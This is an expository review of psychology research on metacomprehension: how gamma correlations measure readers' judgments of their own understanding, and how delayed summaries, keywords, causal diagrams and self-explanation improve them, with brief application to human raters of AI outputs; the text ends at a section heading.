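# Delayed summaries and self-explanation as ways to improve readers' judgments of their own understanding

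## How do researchers measure whether readers know what they have understood?

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text. A student makes this judgment when choosing which chapter to reread before an exam, and an editor makes it when deciding that a manuscript is coherent. Psychologists have studied metacomprehension since the early 1980s and have found that most people do only a little better than chance at telling the texts they have understood from those they have not.

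Keith Thiede, Jennifer Wiley, Thomas Griffin, John Dunlosky and other psychologists then looked for ways to improve readers' judgments of their own understanding. They found that these judgments often become more accurate when readers summarize a text from memory after a delay, explain it to themselves while reading, or learn in advance what kind of test to expect. People who score or approve the outputs of AI systems ("raters" below) also have to judge how well they understand what they read, so the same methods might help them. Whether they would depends partly on what the psychologists measured.

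### The standard experiment

An early approach was to plant an error in a text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave readers a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception, in which one late sentence contradicted something a careful reader could infer from the earlier text. Readers rated their comprehension three times as they read, on a four-point scale. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1986) reviewed this line of work in *Enhancing Calibration* and reported that readers often expressed high confidence after missing contradictions, even between adjacent sentences. This is good evidence that readers misjudge their understanding, but one planted error in one text cannot show whether a reader can tell a well-understood text from a badly understood one.

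The method that replaced it comes from two papers, Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985). Maki and Berry had students read a textbook chapter, rate how well they expected to do on a test of it, and take the test a day later. Glenberg and Epstein used fifteen one-paragraph texts, with a rating and a test for each.

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (2003), Thiede, Anderson and Therriault had 66 students in Chicago read a practice text and then six more, all encyclopedia articles of 1,118 to 1,595 words. After the last article, the students saw each title in turn on a computer and answered the question "How well do you think you understood the passage" on a scale from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well). They then answered six questions on each article. Some students also wrote keywords before giving their ratings, and the experiment was mainly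 designed to test the effect of this exercise. For each student, the researchers correlated the six ratings with the six test scores, then averaged the correlations within each group.

Computing the correlation separately for each reader matters because a correlation across readers can be high even if none of them can tell which of the six articles they understood best. This would happen if strong readers gave high ratings and got high scores, while weak readers gave low ratings and got low scores.

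### Relative and absolute accuracy

Relative accuracy is how well a reader's ratings sort better-understood texts from worse-understood ones. Absolute accuracy is how close a reader's predicted score comes to the actual score. The two can come apart completely, as a small example shows. A reader predicts how many of eight questions he or she will get right on each of four texts, and then takes the tests:

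| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The usual measure of relative accuracy is gamma, the Goodman–Kruskal correlation. To compute it, take every possible pair of texts and check whether the predictions and the scores put the pair in the same order. Four texts make six pairs. For A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D, the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score, so these four pairs are concordant. For A and B, and for C and D, the order is reversed, so these two pairs are discordant. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by their sum:

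gamma = (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

Gamma runs from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to +1 (every pair in the right order), excluding pairs that tie on confidence or score. Glenberg and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the reader ordered one of the remaining pairs correctly minus the probability that he or she ordered it wrongly. A gamma of 0.33 therefore means two pairs right for every one wrong.

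Absolute accuracy measures how close the predictions are to the actual scores. The reader predicted an average of 4 correct answers per text and got 3.5, so the reader was overconfident by half a question. If every prediction were one point higher, at 7, 6, 4 and 3, the order of the texts would not change and gamma would still be 0.33, but overconfidence would triple to one and a half questions. Conversely, a reader who predicted 3, 3, 4 and 4 for the same four texts and got the same scores would show no overconfidence on average but have a gamma of −1.

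Most research on metacomprehension uses relative accuracy. Thiede and colleagues report gamma because it does not depend on a person's overall test performance or tendency to give high ratings. It suits their question of whether students pick the right texts to study again. Absolute accuracy also matters for deciding whether one has studied enough.

Gamma can't be calculated for a reader who gives every text the same rating, so researchers have to drop that person from the analysis. It is also a noisy measure of any one reader. In Glenberg's early experiments, each of the fifteen texts came with a single question, so a reader who got twelve right and three wrong supplied at most 36 usable pairs of texts out of 105, all involving one of the three missed texts. In one such experiment, the standard deviation of individual gammas ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, depending on the group. One person's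 gamma from one session therefore means very little, although averages over many readers are informative.

### How accurate are unaided readers?

Readers don't judge their own understanding very accurately. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer found a mean correlation of 0.24 for readers who had no special help. Narrative reviews, which summarize a literature without pooling it statistically, put the figure at around 0.27, according to Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019) in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also give a typical gamma of 0.25 to 0.27 in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*. Read as gammas, these numbers mean that readers put roughly 62 to 64 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, compared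 with 50 by guessing. Children can do worse, and *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, a 2018 study, cites gammas of zero or lower for them.

People judge some other kinds of learning more accurately. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005) point out in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* that when people study word pairs and predict after a delay which ones they will remember, the correlation between their predictions and their actual recall can reach 0.93. Learners can test their memory for a word pair on the spot by looking at one word and trying to produce the other, but readers have no test that simple for their understanding of a 1,500-word article.

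Even 0.27 may overstate readers' accuracy in some settings. Glenberg and Epstein had music students and physics students read texts from both fields. The mean gamma was 0.24 across all the texts, which looks typical, but only 0.04 within a single field. The students knew that they were better at their own subject, but they could barely tell which texts in that subject they had understood. More background in a field was unrelated to accuracy among the music students and was associated with lower accuracy among the physics students. Hu et al. (2025) report a similar pattern for memory, where expert learners remembered more of the items they had expected to forget, and greater learning ability was associated with worse monitoring.

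### Remembering a text and understanding it

A correlation between readers' judgments and their test scores is a good measure only if the test measures understanding well. Most researchers in this field rely on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory that readers represent a text at three levels. The surface level is memory of the exact words. The textbase is memory of the statements the text makes, whatever the wording. The situation model is a mental model of what the text describes, which readers build by linking the statements to each other and to prior knowledge.

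One of the articles that Thiede and colleagues used, on Norse settlements in the North Atlantic, illustrates the difference. Readers learn that Norse colonists settled the Shetlands around 800, Iceland around 874 and Greenland around 985, and attempted a settlement in Vinland, in America, around 1000. Readers also learn that Scandinavia before the Viking age had no states, only local chieftains who protected their followers and competed with rivals, often through warfare and blood feuds.

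A detail question on the article is which place Norse colonists settled first: Greenland, Iceland, the Shetlands or Vinland. Anyone with a decent textbase can answer that it was the Shetlands. An inference question is which modern group most resembles the chieftainships: urban gangs, Midwest farmers, state legislators or college students. The answer is urban gangs, which the article never mentions. The reader has to picture armed local bosses with no government above them and match that picture to something he or she already knows. Neither question tests the surface level. To test that, Glenberg and colleagues showed readers a sentence from a text beside a close paraphrase and had them pick the original.

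Wiley and colleagues criticize the Norse article as test material because it is mostly a chronology, and the textbase and the situation model are nearly the same when a text has few causal links. A study that uses such texts may measure whether readers know what they remember. They prefer texts that explain a mechanism, as one of Glenberg and Epstein's paragraphs does. It explains that rising blood sugar activates a brain center that reduces eating, while falling blood sugar activates another that prompts it. The test item adds that insulin injections lower blood sugar, and the reader has to say whether an injection would make a full animal eat more. The correct answer is yes, but readers cannot work that out from memory of the paragraph alone.

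Of the fourteen Glenberg and Epstein texts that Wiley and colleagues examined, only six had a mainly explanatory structure. Some of the others also had test items that readers could get "wrong" despite following the argument, because they did not share the values behind it. For example, one text argued against capital punishment on the ground that nobody can undo an execution, and its test item assumed that a prosthetic limb makes up for an amputation.

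Poor tests may explain some of the low correlations in the older literature, but they are unlikely to explain all of them. Glenberg and colleagues tried verbatim questions, inference questions and questions about whether an idea had appeared in the text, and the mean gammas stayed close to zero for nearly all of them. They also raised the number of questions per text from one to four. With a delay of about twenty minutes between reading and test, the mean gamma was −0.13, which was not reliably different from zero.

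### What readers go by

The prevailing explanation for why the ratings are so poor is that readers cannot observe their own understanding directly and must infer it from signs, called cues. Many cues have little to do with understanding. Griffin and colleagues list familiarity with the topic, interest in it, confidence in one's own ability, and even text length or type size. Other cues come from reading the particular text but track memory for its details, such as how easily a name or a date comes back. Those cues can predict performance on a test of details fairly well and still mislead a reader about an inference test. Better cues for an inference test come from building or using the situation model, such as a sense that the parts cohere or confusion on reaching a conclusion that is supposed to follow from what came before. When Thiede, Griffin, Wiley and Anderson asked readers in 2010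 what they had based their ratings on, most of the answers concerned memory or general impressions, and the readers who used situation-model cues were more accurate.

Much earlier, Glenberg and colleagues had found evidence that readers rely on a misleading cue, familiarity. One group of students rated how familiar the central point of each of fifteen texts seemed, while a separate group rated their confidence and took an inference test. Across the texts, the first group's familiarity ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the second group's confidence but only 0.04 with its test performance. These are averages over groups, so they cannot show what any single reader was thinking. But a reanalysis of the music and physics students' ratings also suggests that readers use poor cues. The researchers replaced each student's real ratings with one number for every music text, based on the student's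 experience with music, and another for every physics text. The mean gamma barely changed, so the real ratings carried little or no more information about individual texts than ratings that could have been made without reading them.

### From readers to raters

A rater's job resembles this experiment without the test. The rater reads an output, has the impression of having followed it, and then scores it or signs off on it as good enough to accept. No inference questions follow that could reveal a false impression. The University of Freiburg's interview with Prinz, Hoffmann (2021), in *Self-regulated learning*, opens with an everyday example of this problem, in which people think they have understood a text until they try to explain it to someone and don't know what to say.

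Both kinds of accuracy matter for the rater's decision. Relative accuracy would help a rater choose which outputs need a second reading. Signing off also involves a threshold, and an overconfident rater may accept texts they have understood poorly. Suppose the reader in the worked example accepts any text with a predicted score of at least 4. With the original predictions, A and B pass. If every prediction were one point higher, C would pass too, even though the reader answered only two of its eight questions correctly, and gamma would be unchanged. A rater can also understand an output perfectly well and fail to notice that it is false.

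Would raters make better sign-off decisions if they had to summarize or explain an output before scoring it? The attempt would at least give them evidence of whether they understood it, other than a feeling of familiarity.

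## What happens when readers summarize a text after a delay?

Readers who summarize texts from memory after a delay are usually much better at telling which ones they have understood. Thiede and Anderson reported the first evidence for this, from two experiments with college students, in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (2003). All the students followed the usual procedure of reading a set of texts, rating their understanding of each and taking tests on them. Some summarized each text right after reading it. Others read the whole set before summarizing each text, so they read other texts during the delay. A control group wrote no summaries.

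In the first experiment, the mean gamma was 0.60 for students who summarized after a delay and 0.28 for the control group. In the second, the means were 0.55 and 0.23. A gamma of 0.60 means putting about 80 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order. Students who summarized immediately were much less accurate than those who waited, so writing a summary was not enough without the delay.

Both experiments were small, with 24 students per group in the first and 30 in the second, and the confidence interval for the first one's effect almost reaches zero. But the second experiment produced nearly the same difference, and later experiments with college students had similar results. Anderson and Thiede, in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, tested 87 more students and again found an improvement only when students wrote their summaries after a delay.

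In a stricter version, *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use* (Thiede, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) compared the same students under three conditions. In three sessions about five days apart, they wrote no summaries, immediate summaries or delayed summaries, in an order that varied from student to student. Each session used five texts of 600 to 800 words, adapted from practice materials for the ACT, an American college admissions test. Students saw only a text's title on the computer when asked to summarize it. The test had ten multiple-choice questions per text, which required inference or application rather than memory of details.

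Of the 106 students with complete data, 74 came from an introductory psychology course and 32 from a remedial reading course. Delayed summaries raised the psychology students' mean gamma from 0.21 to 0.63 and the remedial readers' from 0.08 to 0.48. Immediate summaries did not help either group. The remedial readers remained less accurate than the psychology students under the same conditions, but with delayed summaries they judged their own understanding more accurately than psychology students who wrote no summaries. One weakness is that the analysis leaves out 36 of the 142 students who started, because they dropped out, skipped the questions about how they had made their ratings, or gave every text the same rating.

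The students also gave lower ratings in both summary sessions than in the session without summaries. Immediate summaries therefore made them less confident but no better at identifying the texts they had misunderstood. A rater affected in the same way, who approved outputs only above a fixed level of confidence, would approve fewer of them but be no better at choosing which to reject.

### Keywords and a second reading

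Thiede and Anderson's experiments ended with the test, so they could not show whether a more accurate judgment helps the reader. Begg, Martin and Needham (1992) had given reason to doubt that it does. They found that people who judged their learning less accurately remembered more, and concluded that "memory monitoring does not make a valuable contribution to memory."

Thiede and colleagues thought that such experiments had left people no way to use their judgments. Begg, Martin and Needham fixed the study time for every item, so people could not spend longer on the items they knew they had learned badly. According to a common theory, people study until they believe they know as much as they want to. If so, accurate judgments would help them choose the right material to restudy.

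To test this, Thiede and colleagues gave their 66 students, whose ratings of six encyclopedia articles appeared in the previous section, a chance to reread. They also replaced the summary with a much shorter task, a list of five keywords that captured the essence of an article. The students saw an example (for an article on the Titanic, one might write "iceberg," "shipwreck" and "tragedy") but had no training. The experiment then went as follows:

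1. The researchers assigned 22 students at random to each of three groups. The delayed-keyword group read all six articles and then wrote keywords for each, with only its title on the screen. The immediate-keyword group wrote keywords after each article, before starting the next. The no-keyword group just read.
2. Everyone rated the articles and took the first test, in which half of the questions were about details and half required inference.
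3. The computer told each student how many questions he or she had answered correctly in total, but not the score for any one article. Students still had to judge for themselves which articles they had failed to understand.
4. Each student chose which articles to reread, from none to all six, and reread them.
5. Everyone took a second test on all six articles, with twelve questions per article. Half of the questions were new.

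The delayed-keyword group had a mean gamma of about 0.58, compared with 0.28 for the no-keyword group. The immediate-keyword group was no more accurate than the no-keyword group. The difference among the three groups was statistically significant, F(2, 63) = 4.07, and close in size to what Thiede and Anderson had found with full summaries, so five words per article seem to have been enough to improve accuracy.

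In this design, the immediate-keyword group wrote its keywords sooner after reading than the delayed group did, but also longer before giving its ratings, and either difference could have affected the ratings' accuracy. Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) separated these intervals in *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy* and found that only the delay between reading and writing affected accuracy.

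The table below shows the results for rereading. The first row is the gamma correlation between a student's ratings and choices of what to reread. It would be −1 for a student who rated every article chosen for rereading lower than every article not chosen. The test scores are proportions of correct answers.

| | Delayed keywords | Immediate keywords | No keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma between rating and choice to reread | −0.79 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
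| Articles chosen, out of six | 2.59 | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| First test: chosen articles | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| First test: other articles | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Second test: chosen articles | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Second test: other articles | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

All three groups tended to reread the articles they had rated lowest, but the delayed-keyword group did so much more consistently. Among pairs of differently rated articles where a student chose to reread only one, the chosen article had the lower rating about nine times out of ten in the delayed-keyword group, compared with about two times out of three in the other groups. The students chose after taking the first test, which may explain part of this difference, because those whose ratings had turned out to be wrong had a reason to ignore them.

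The delayed-keyword group also chose the right articles to reread. On the first test, these students answered only 27 percent of the questions correctly for the articles they chose, compared with 78 percent for the others. The lower score is about what guessing would produce if all the questions had four options, like the published examples. The no-keyword group scored 44 percent on the articles it chose and 55 percent on the rest, so its choices were only slightly better than random, even though these students had already answered six questions on each article.

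### From better judgment to better understanding

The three groups did about equally well on the first test, so writing keywords did not directly improve understanding. The delayed-keyword group scored higher only after rereading. On the second test it answered 69 percent of the old questions correctly, compared with 56 percent in the no-keyword group and 53 percent in the immediate-keyword group. On the new questions the scores were 66, 55 and 51 percent, in the same order, so the delayed-keyword students had not just worked out the answers to questions they remembered. They also had not reread more than the other students, since all three groups chose between two and three articles on average.

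The delayed-keyword students probably scored higher on the second test because they reread the articles they had misunderstood. Students gain little from rereading an article they already understand, and if they skip one they misunderstood, they will probably fail its questions again. Better judgment therefore helps readers only if they can act on it. If the experiment had ended after the first test, the delayed-keyword students would have judged their own understanding more accurately but scored no higher than the others.

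Part of the gain on the chosen articles, from 27 to 71 percent, probably reflects bad luck on the first test, since a very low score on six questions usually includes some. Good luck on the first test may likewise explain why the delayed-keyword group's scores on the articles it did not reread fell from 78 to 67 percent. Luck on the first test can't easily explain why the group did better on the second test as a whole, because the researchers had assigned students to groups at random.

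Choosing the right articles to reread may also not fully explain the delayed-keyword group's improvement. The no-keyword group had plenty of room to improve on the articles it reread, yet its scores on them rose only from 44 to 57 percent. Perhaps trying to come up with keywords showed the delayed-keyword students what they were missing within an article, so they knew what to look for when rereading. A group that reread articles the researchers picked would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

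Later evidence is stronger for the link between readers' judgments and their choices of what to reread than for the link between those choices and understanding. In *Generating Keywords Improves Metacomprehension and Self-Regulation in Elementary and Middle School Children*, De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues (2011) used the keyword task with 94 seventh graders and found that more accurate judgments went with better choices. But the children had no time to reread anything, so the experiment could not show whether those choices would have improved their understanding.

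Brasfield (2024), in *A Metacomprehension Study*, tested a model in which the right expectation about a test makes readers' ratings of their understanding more accurate, more accurate ratings lead to better choices of what to restudy, and better choices improve understanding. The experiment changed what its 131 participants expected from the test instead of having them write anything. They read five texts, rated their understanding of them, chose which to restudy, and took tests before and after restudying. The accuracy of their ratings affected which texts they chose, as the theory predicts, and was also related to their test scores, but the data did not support the full model. So Thiede and colleagues' result is good evidence that delayed keywords can lead to better learning when people are free to reread, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right texts.

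Raters might have more ways to act on a judgment than these students did. A rater who can't write a decent summary of an AI output could reread it, ask a colleague, or refuse to sign off. But if raters have a fixed time per output and must approve or reject it on the spot, knowing that they haven't understood it would be much less useful. Begg, Martin and Needham's participants were in a similar position.

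### Diagrams of cause and effect

A later variant of the task asks readers for the connections between a text's ideas, which a list of keywords can leave out. In *Can students evaluate their understanding of cause-and-effect relations?*, Van Loon, de Bruin and colleagues (2014) had adolescents read six texts, predict their scores, choose texts to restudy and take a test. One group completed a diagram of each text's causal chain right after reading it, and another did so after a delay. The researchers supplied the outline of each diagram, and students filled in the empty boxes with the events that led from one step to the next. A control group looked for differences between two pictures instead.

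Delayed diagrams worked about as well as delayed summaries had with college students. The mean gamma was 0.56 for the delayed-diagram group and 0.07 for the control group. When van de Pol and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019, the means were 0.43 and 0.00, respectively. In van Loon and colleagues' experiment, students in every group followed their predictions equally closely when choosing what to restudy. In the keyword experiment, by contrast, the delayed-keyword group followed its ratings more closely than the other groups did. But students who follow their predictions will still make better choices if those predictions are more accurate.

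The benefit was also narrow. Delayed diagrams made students better at judging whether they had learned the causal relations in a text, but no better at judging whether they had learned its facts. This makes sense if students judge by how well the task went, because filling in a causal chain reveals little about whether they remember a date or a quantity. If the same is true of raters, the writing task should match what they are supposed to check. A rater who reconstructs the argument of an AI-written report may discover that they never followed it, but still wrongly believe they took in its figures.

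For sign-off, it also matters whether these tasks bring predicted scores closer to actual ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Scaffolding self-regulated learning from causal-relations texts* (Pijeira-Díaz, van de Pol and colleagues, 2023), a study of 427 Dutch secondary students, found that diagrams improved both absolute and relative accuracy. Telling students to assess their own diagrams added nothing, apparently because they were already doing so. FORRT's *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that keywords improved relative accuracy in Waldeyer and Roelle (2020) but did not reduce bias, the average amount by which students over- or underestimate their scores. A task can therefore help readers find the texts they understood least without making them less overconfident overall.

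Students may also fill in a diagram wrongly without noticing. In *The role of feedback on students' diagramming*, Braumann, van de Pol and colleagues had students work through six texts, judging their understanding of each one and being tested on it before moving to the next, so they read nothing else between a text and its diagram. Only students who could compare their diagram with a correct one judged their understanding more accurately and understood the texts better. In a follow-up, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 20 undergraduates and then asked them to describe what they had been thinking. The students seemed to use the correct diagrams to find their own mistakes. A rater usually has no correct summary of an AI output to compare with, and may have to rely on noticing what they cannot reconstruct.

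## Why does the delay matter?

Summarizing texts reliably helps students tell which ones they have understood only if they wait a while after reading before they write the summaries. The usual explanation is that some of what readers remember about a text fades within minutes, while their understanding of it lasts longer. Psychologists agree less on what readers base their judgments on when they write a delayed summary. Readers may go by how much they can recall, or by whether they can recall the ideas that connect the parts of the text.

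### What fades and what lasts

The first version of this explanation, which Thiede and colleagues took from Thiede and Anderson, concerns short-term and long-term memory. Someone who has just read the paragraph on blood sugar and appetite can easily list keywords such as "insulin," "brain" and "hunger," even without having understood it, because the words are still in short-term memory. Listing keywords is just as easy for a paragraph the reader did understand, so the ease doesn't help them tell the two apart. After reading several other texts, the reader has to retrieve the keywords from long-term memory, and remembers plenty from a text they understood well but very little from one they understood badly.

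In 2005 Thiede, Dunlosky, Griffin and Wiley restated the explanation in terms of Kintsch's three levels, and this situation-model hypothesis is now the standard account. It has five steps:

1. As people read, they store the wording (the surface level) and the statements (the textbase). They build a good situation model only if they follow the text.
2. Just after reading, the wording and the statements are easy to reach, and they are enough for a passable summary of almost any text.
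3. Memory for the wording and the statements then fades quickly, while the situation model holds up much better. The evidence for this step comes mainly from a 1990 study of sentence memory by Kintsch and others.
4. After a delay, the reader has to summarize from the situation model. That is easy for texts with a good one and hard for the rest.
5. Inference questions also draw on the situation model, so the texts that were hard to summarize tend to be the ones with low scores.

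The two versions make different predictions about tests of detail. If the delay only clears short-term memory, a delayed summary should help readers predict their results on any later test, including one on names and dates. If the delay makes readers rely on the situation model, a delayed summary should help mostly with inference tests. The results so far don't clearly favor either version. Delayed keywords improved accuracy even though half of the test questions were about details. However, van Loon and colleagues' delayed diagrams improved students' judgments about causal relations but not about facts. Another problem for the short-term version is that short-term memory holds only a few items, so it could not have held most of a 1,500-word article.

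### The same effect with word pairs

The short-term version resembles an older explanation for a finding about word pairs. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people study pairs of words and judge how likely they were to recall the second word later when they saw the first. These judgments had a correlation of 0.38 with actual recall when people made them right after studying each pair, and about 0.9 when they made them after studying about ten other items. *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later* reports that a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber confirmed the improvement and found it at every length of delay. The delays were usually between one and ten minutes.

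Nelson and Dunlosky proposed that right after studying a word pair, people still have the second word in short-term memory, so they feel they know every pair. If so, clearing short-term memory should work as well as waiting. Bui and colleagues tested this by having people do other tasks, such as math problems, between studying a pair and judging it. *A Review of Judgments of Learning and Executive Functions in Spaced Learning* reports that these early judgments were as accurate as delayed ones, but only when the tasks were demanding enough. What people do during the delay therefore seems to matter more than how long it lasts.

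*A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* describes Spellman and Bjork's suggestion that people who judge after a delay first try to recall the word, then base their rating on how the attempt went. Recalling something also tends to strengthen the memory of it, so a successful attempt could itself make a high rating accurate. This effect probably isn't the main reason delayed keywords improve readers' judgments, because the three keyword groups did about equally well on the first test.

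Postponing ratings is enough to make them more accurate for word pairs, but it has not worked consistently for texts. Wiley and colleagues cite one early study in which a delay between reading and rating sometimes helped, and a 1998 study by Ruth Maki in which delayed ratings were less accurate than immediate ones. In a second experiment in their 2010 paper, Thiede and colleagues had 21 remedial readers rate some texts right after reading each one and others after reading a set of five, and found no difference in accuracy. The control groups in the keyword and summary experiments had also read every text before rating any, and the accuracy of their ratings was still poor.

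A likely reason is that readers have no equivalent of trying to recall the second word of a pair. They can notice that an article's topic feels familiar and rate their understanding 5 out of 7 without trying to recall any of the text.

### Which delay, and which task?

In the original keyword experiment, the delayed group wrote its six lists in a row, while the immediate group read an article between lists. Perhaps the delayed group did better because writing the lists consecutively let it compare them.

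In 2005, Thiede and colleagues isolated the delay between reading and writing in the first two of their four experiments. They found that the gap between one list and the next made no important difference.

The remaining two experiments tested whether other delayed tasks would also work. Readers who came back to a text after a delay but only thought about it, or read keywords for it, were no more accurate than usual. Reading keywords probably fails because someone else has already done the recalling. Why thinking about a text fails is less obvious, since a person who thinks hard about it presumably recalls some of it. Perhaps many readers stop as soon as the topic feels familiar, which they can't do when they have five blanks to fill. If so, telling raters to "consider carefully whether you understood this" will achieve little, because they can't visibly fail at it.

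To judge their understanding more accurately, readers have to produce something after their memory of the text has had time to fade. These experiments show this for keywords, but they don't show what aspect of the writing readers base their ratings on.

### How much comes back, or what comes back?

The main rival to the situation-model hypothesis is the accessibility hypothesis, which the psychologist Asher Koriat developed in the 1990s to explain how people judge their own memory. According to Madison and Fulton (2021), in *The influence of summary modality on metacomprehension accuracy*, the hypothesis is that people judge their knowledge by how much they can recall, so they are more confident when more comes to mind, even if some of it is wrong, repetitive or irrelevant.

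This hypothesis can also explain the effect of the delay. Right after reading, readers can recall a lot from every text, so the amount is a poor guide to how well they learned any one of them. Later the amounts differ, and readers probably learned a text well if they can still recall a lot of it. The two hypotheses differ on what kind of recall should raise a rating. For example, one student might remember four dates and three place names from the Norse article but have no idea how the chieftainships worked. Another might have forgotten the dates but remember that people depended on local chieftains for protection because there was no state. The first student should feel more confident if readers judge by the amount they recall, and the second if they judge by their situation model.

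Anderson and Thiede tested the two hypotheses against each other in their 2008 study. Students who summarized the texts after a delay based their ratings more on gist, while students who summarized them immediately based their ratings more on details. Because the delayed group's ratings were also more accurate, Anderson and Thiede concluded that the results fit the situation-model hypothesis.

The results show that the ratings followed better material after a delay, but they don't prove that readers preferred that material. If details fade faster than gist, most of what students can still write down after a delay is gist, so students who judged only by how much they could write would also appear to be judging by gist. To rule this out, an experiment would need to use texts that leave readers with many details but a poor grasp of the whole, even after a delay, and check whether readers feel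 confident that they understand them.

### What readers report going by

In their 2010 comparison of no summaries, immediate summaries and delayed summaries, Thiede and colleagues asked students directly how they had decided between a high and a low rating. The students answered in their own words in each session, after rating the texts and before taking the tests. Research assistants then sorted the answers into types. Some students based their ratings on features of the text, such as its length or vocabulary. Some used their interest in the topic or familiarity with it (one gave a low rating "because I think Beethoven is boring"). Others considered how well they could remember the text, and a few considered whether they could explain it.

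In the session without summaries, the mean gammas for students who named only one type of cue were as follows:

| What students said they went by | Mean gamma |
|---|---|
| Features of the text | −0.03 |
| Interest or familiarity | 0.19 |
| Ability to remember the text | 0.20 |
| Ability to explain the text | 0.71 |

The last cue was by far the best, but only 11 students in the experiment mentioned it. Memory was the most common answer overall, although almost half of the remedial readers mentioned features of the text.

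Thirty students said they had judged their understanding by how much they remembered, both when they wrote immediate summaries and when they wrote delayed ones. Their mean gamma was 0.25 with immediate summaries, about the same as for unaided readers, and 0.67 with delayed summaries. Because the same students reported using the same method both times, this is the best evidence that the delay can help readers without teaching them to look for better cues. They can keep asking themselves how much they remember, and after a delay the answer better reflects what they understood.

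That finding suggests that both hypotheses may be partly right. Most readers may judge their understanding by what they can recall, roughly as Koriat's hypothesis says. This may work after a delay because what they can recall then depends more on what they understood, as the situation-model hypothesis says. But the researchers counted both "I remembered a lot of facts" and "I remembered the main ideas" as memory. The thirty students may therefore have switched from relying on facts to relying on main ideas between sessions, as Anderson and Thiede's results would suggest, and stayed in the same category.

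The students also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had thought about their summaries when rating the texts. Doing so went with better judgment only when they had written the summaries after a delay. With delayed summaries, 78 percent of the psychology students and 44 percent of the remedial readers said yes. The mean gamma was 0.73 for the psychology students who said yes and 0.37 for those who said no. For the remedial readers, it was 0.70 and 0.44. With immediate summaries, more than 60 percent of each group said yes, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The remedial readers who thought about their delayed summaries were about as accurate as the psychology students who did, which suggests that part of the gap between the groups came from ignoring the summary rather than from being unable to write one.

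People are often wrong about how they reach their own judgments, as Thiede and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that answers made up at random would not have been related to accuracy. That is a fair defense of the answers as a whole, but it doesn't show that the cues caused the accuracy, because students who think about their summaries may simply be more careful.

Writing summaries also did not measurably help students who, in all three sessions, said they based their judgments only on features of the text or on their own interest and familiarity. If raters behave the same way, one who approves AI outputs because they are clear and well organized might struggle to write a delayed summary and still approve the output. Raters may need to be told to base their judgment on how the summary went.

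### What remains uncertain

Madison and Fulton's own experiment complicates both hypotheses. They compared delayed written summaries with delayed spoken ones and with no summaries. Earlier studies had found that people include more gist when they speak, which suggested that speaking might help. But those studies had also found more words and more distortions in speech, which could make people overconfident if they judge their understanding by how much they say. Written summaries improved relative accuracy compared with no summaries, but spoken summaries did not reliably do so.

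Writers and speakers both recalled the texts after a delay, so if speaking really is less effective than writing, fading memory cannot be the whole explanation. Writers can reread what they have written, which gives them another chance to notice what is missing. However, the experiment is weak evidence that speaking is less effective. Writers differed reliably from the control group and speakers did not, but this does not establish a difference between writers and speakers.

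The participants seem to have used several cues at once. *Influence of Summary Modality on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, a thesis from Idaho State University, where Madison and Fulton worked, reports that readers' ratings were related to both the length and the quality of their summaries. Amount and gist may therefore both affect the ratings, and Madison and Fulton say they do not treat the two hypotheses as competing.

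A third explanation, called transfer-appropriate monitoring, is that a judgment predicts test performance better the more closely it resembles the test. A delayed summary resembles the test because both require the reader to retrieve the text some time after reading it. In 2010 Thiede and colleagues argued against this explanation because self-explanation, which readers do while reading, also improves accuracy. This shows that accuracy can improve without the resemblance, but the resemblance may still contribute when the task is a delayed summary.

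For raters, the most important open question is how writing a long, fluent but wrong summary affects their confidence. If readers judge their understanding mainly by how much they write, such a summary could make a rater more confident in an output they have misunderstood. That mistake is less likely if readers judge mainly by gist.

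## Does explaining a text to yourself while reading work as well?

Readers who explain a text to themselves as they read can become about as good at judging their own understanding as readers who summarize it after a delay. But the results for self-explanation are less consistent, and it does not always help.

On the usual account, a delayed summary works because the reader waits until the details have faded and then finds out whether they still have a situation model. In theory, self-explanation lets readers judge their understanding accurately as soon as they finish the text. A reader can repeat two statements without understanding them, but to explain how they fit together, the reader has to build that part of the situation model or notice that it is missing.

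An article on ice ages, which Griffin, Wiley and Thiede used in two experiments they published in 2008, shows what this involves. The article says that sea levels fell during the last ice age because so much water was frozen, and that the air then contained less carbon dioxide. Later it says that carbon dioxide keeps heat from escaping into space. A reader who is explaining the article might think at that point:

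> The water in the glaciers came from the sea, so if they melt, the sea should rise again. More carbon dioxide means more heat, and heat melts ice. That fits with there being less carbon dioxide in the ice age. But did the cold lower the carbon dioxide, or did the low carbon dioxide cause the cold? I don't think that was in the text.

One test item for this article was whether higher levels of carbon dioxide lead to higher sea levels. This reader has already worked out that they do, but has also found a question they can't answer, which is a reason to rate the article slightly lower than one where everything made sense.

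### Is it just the extra reading?

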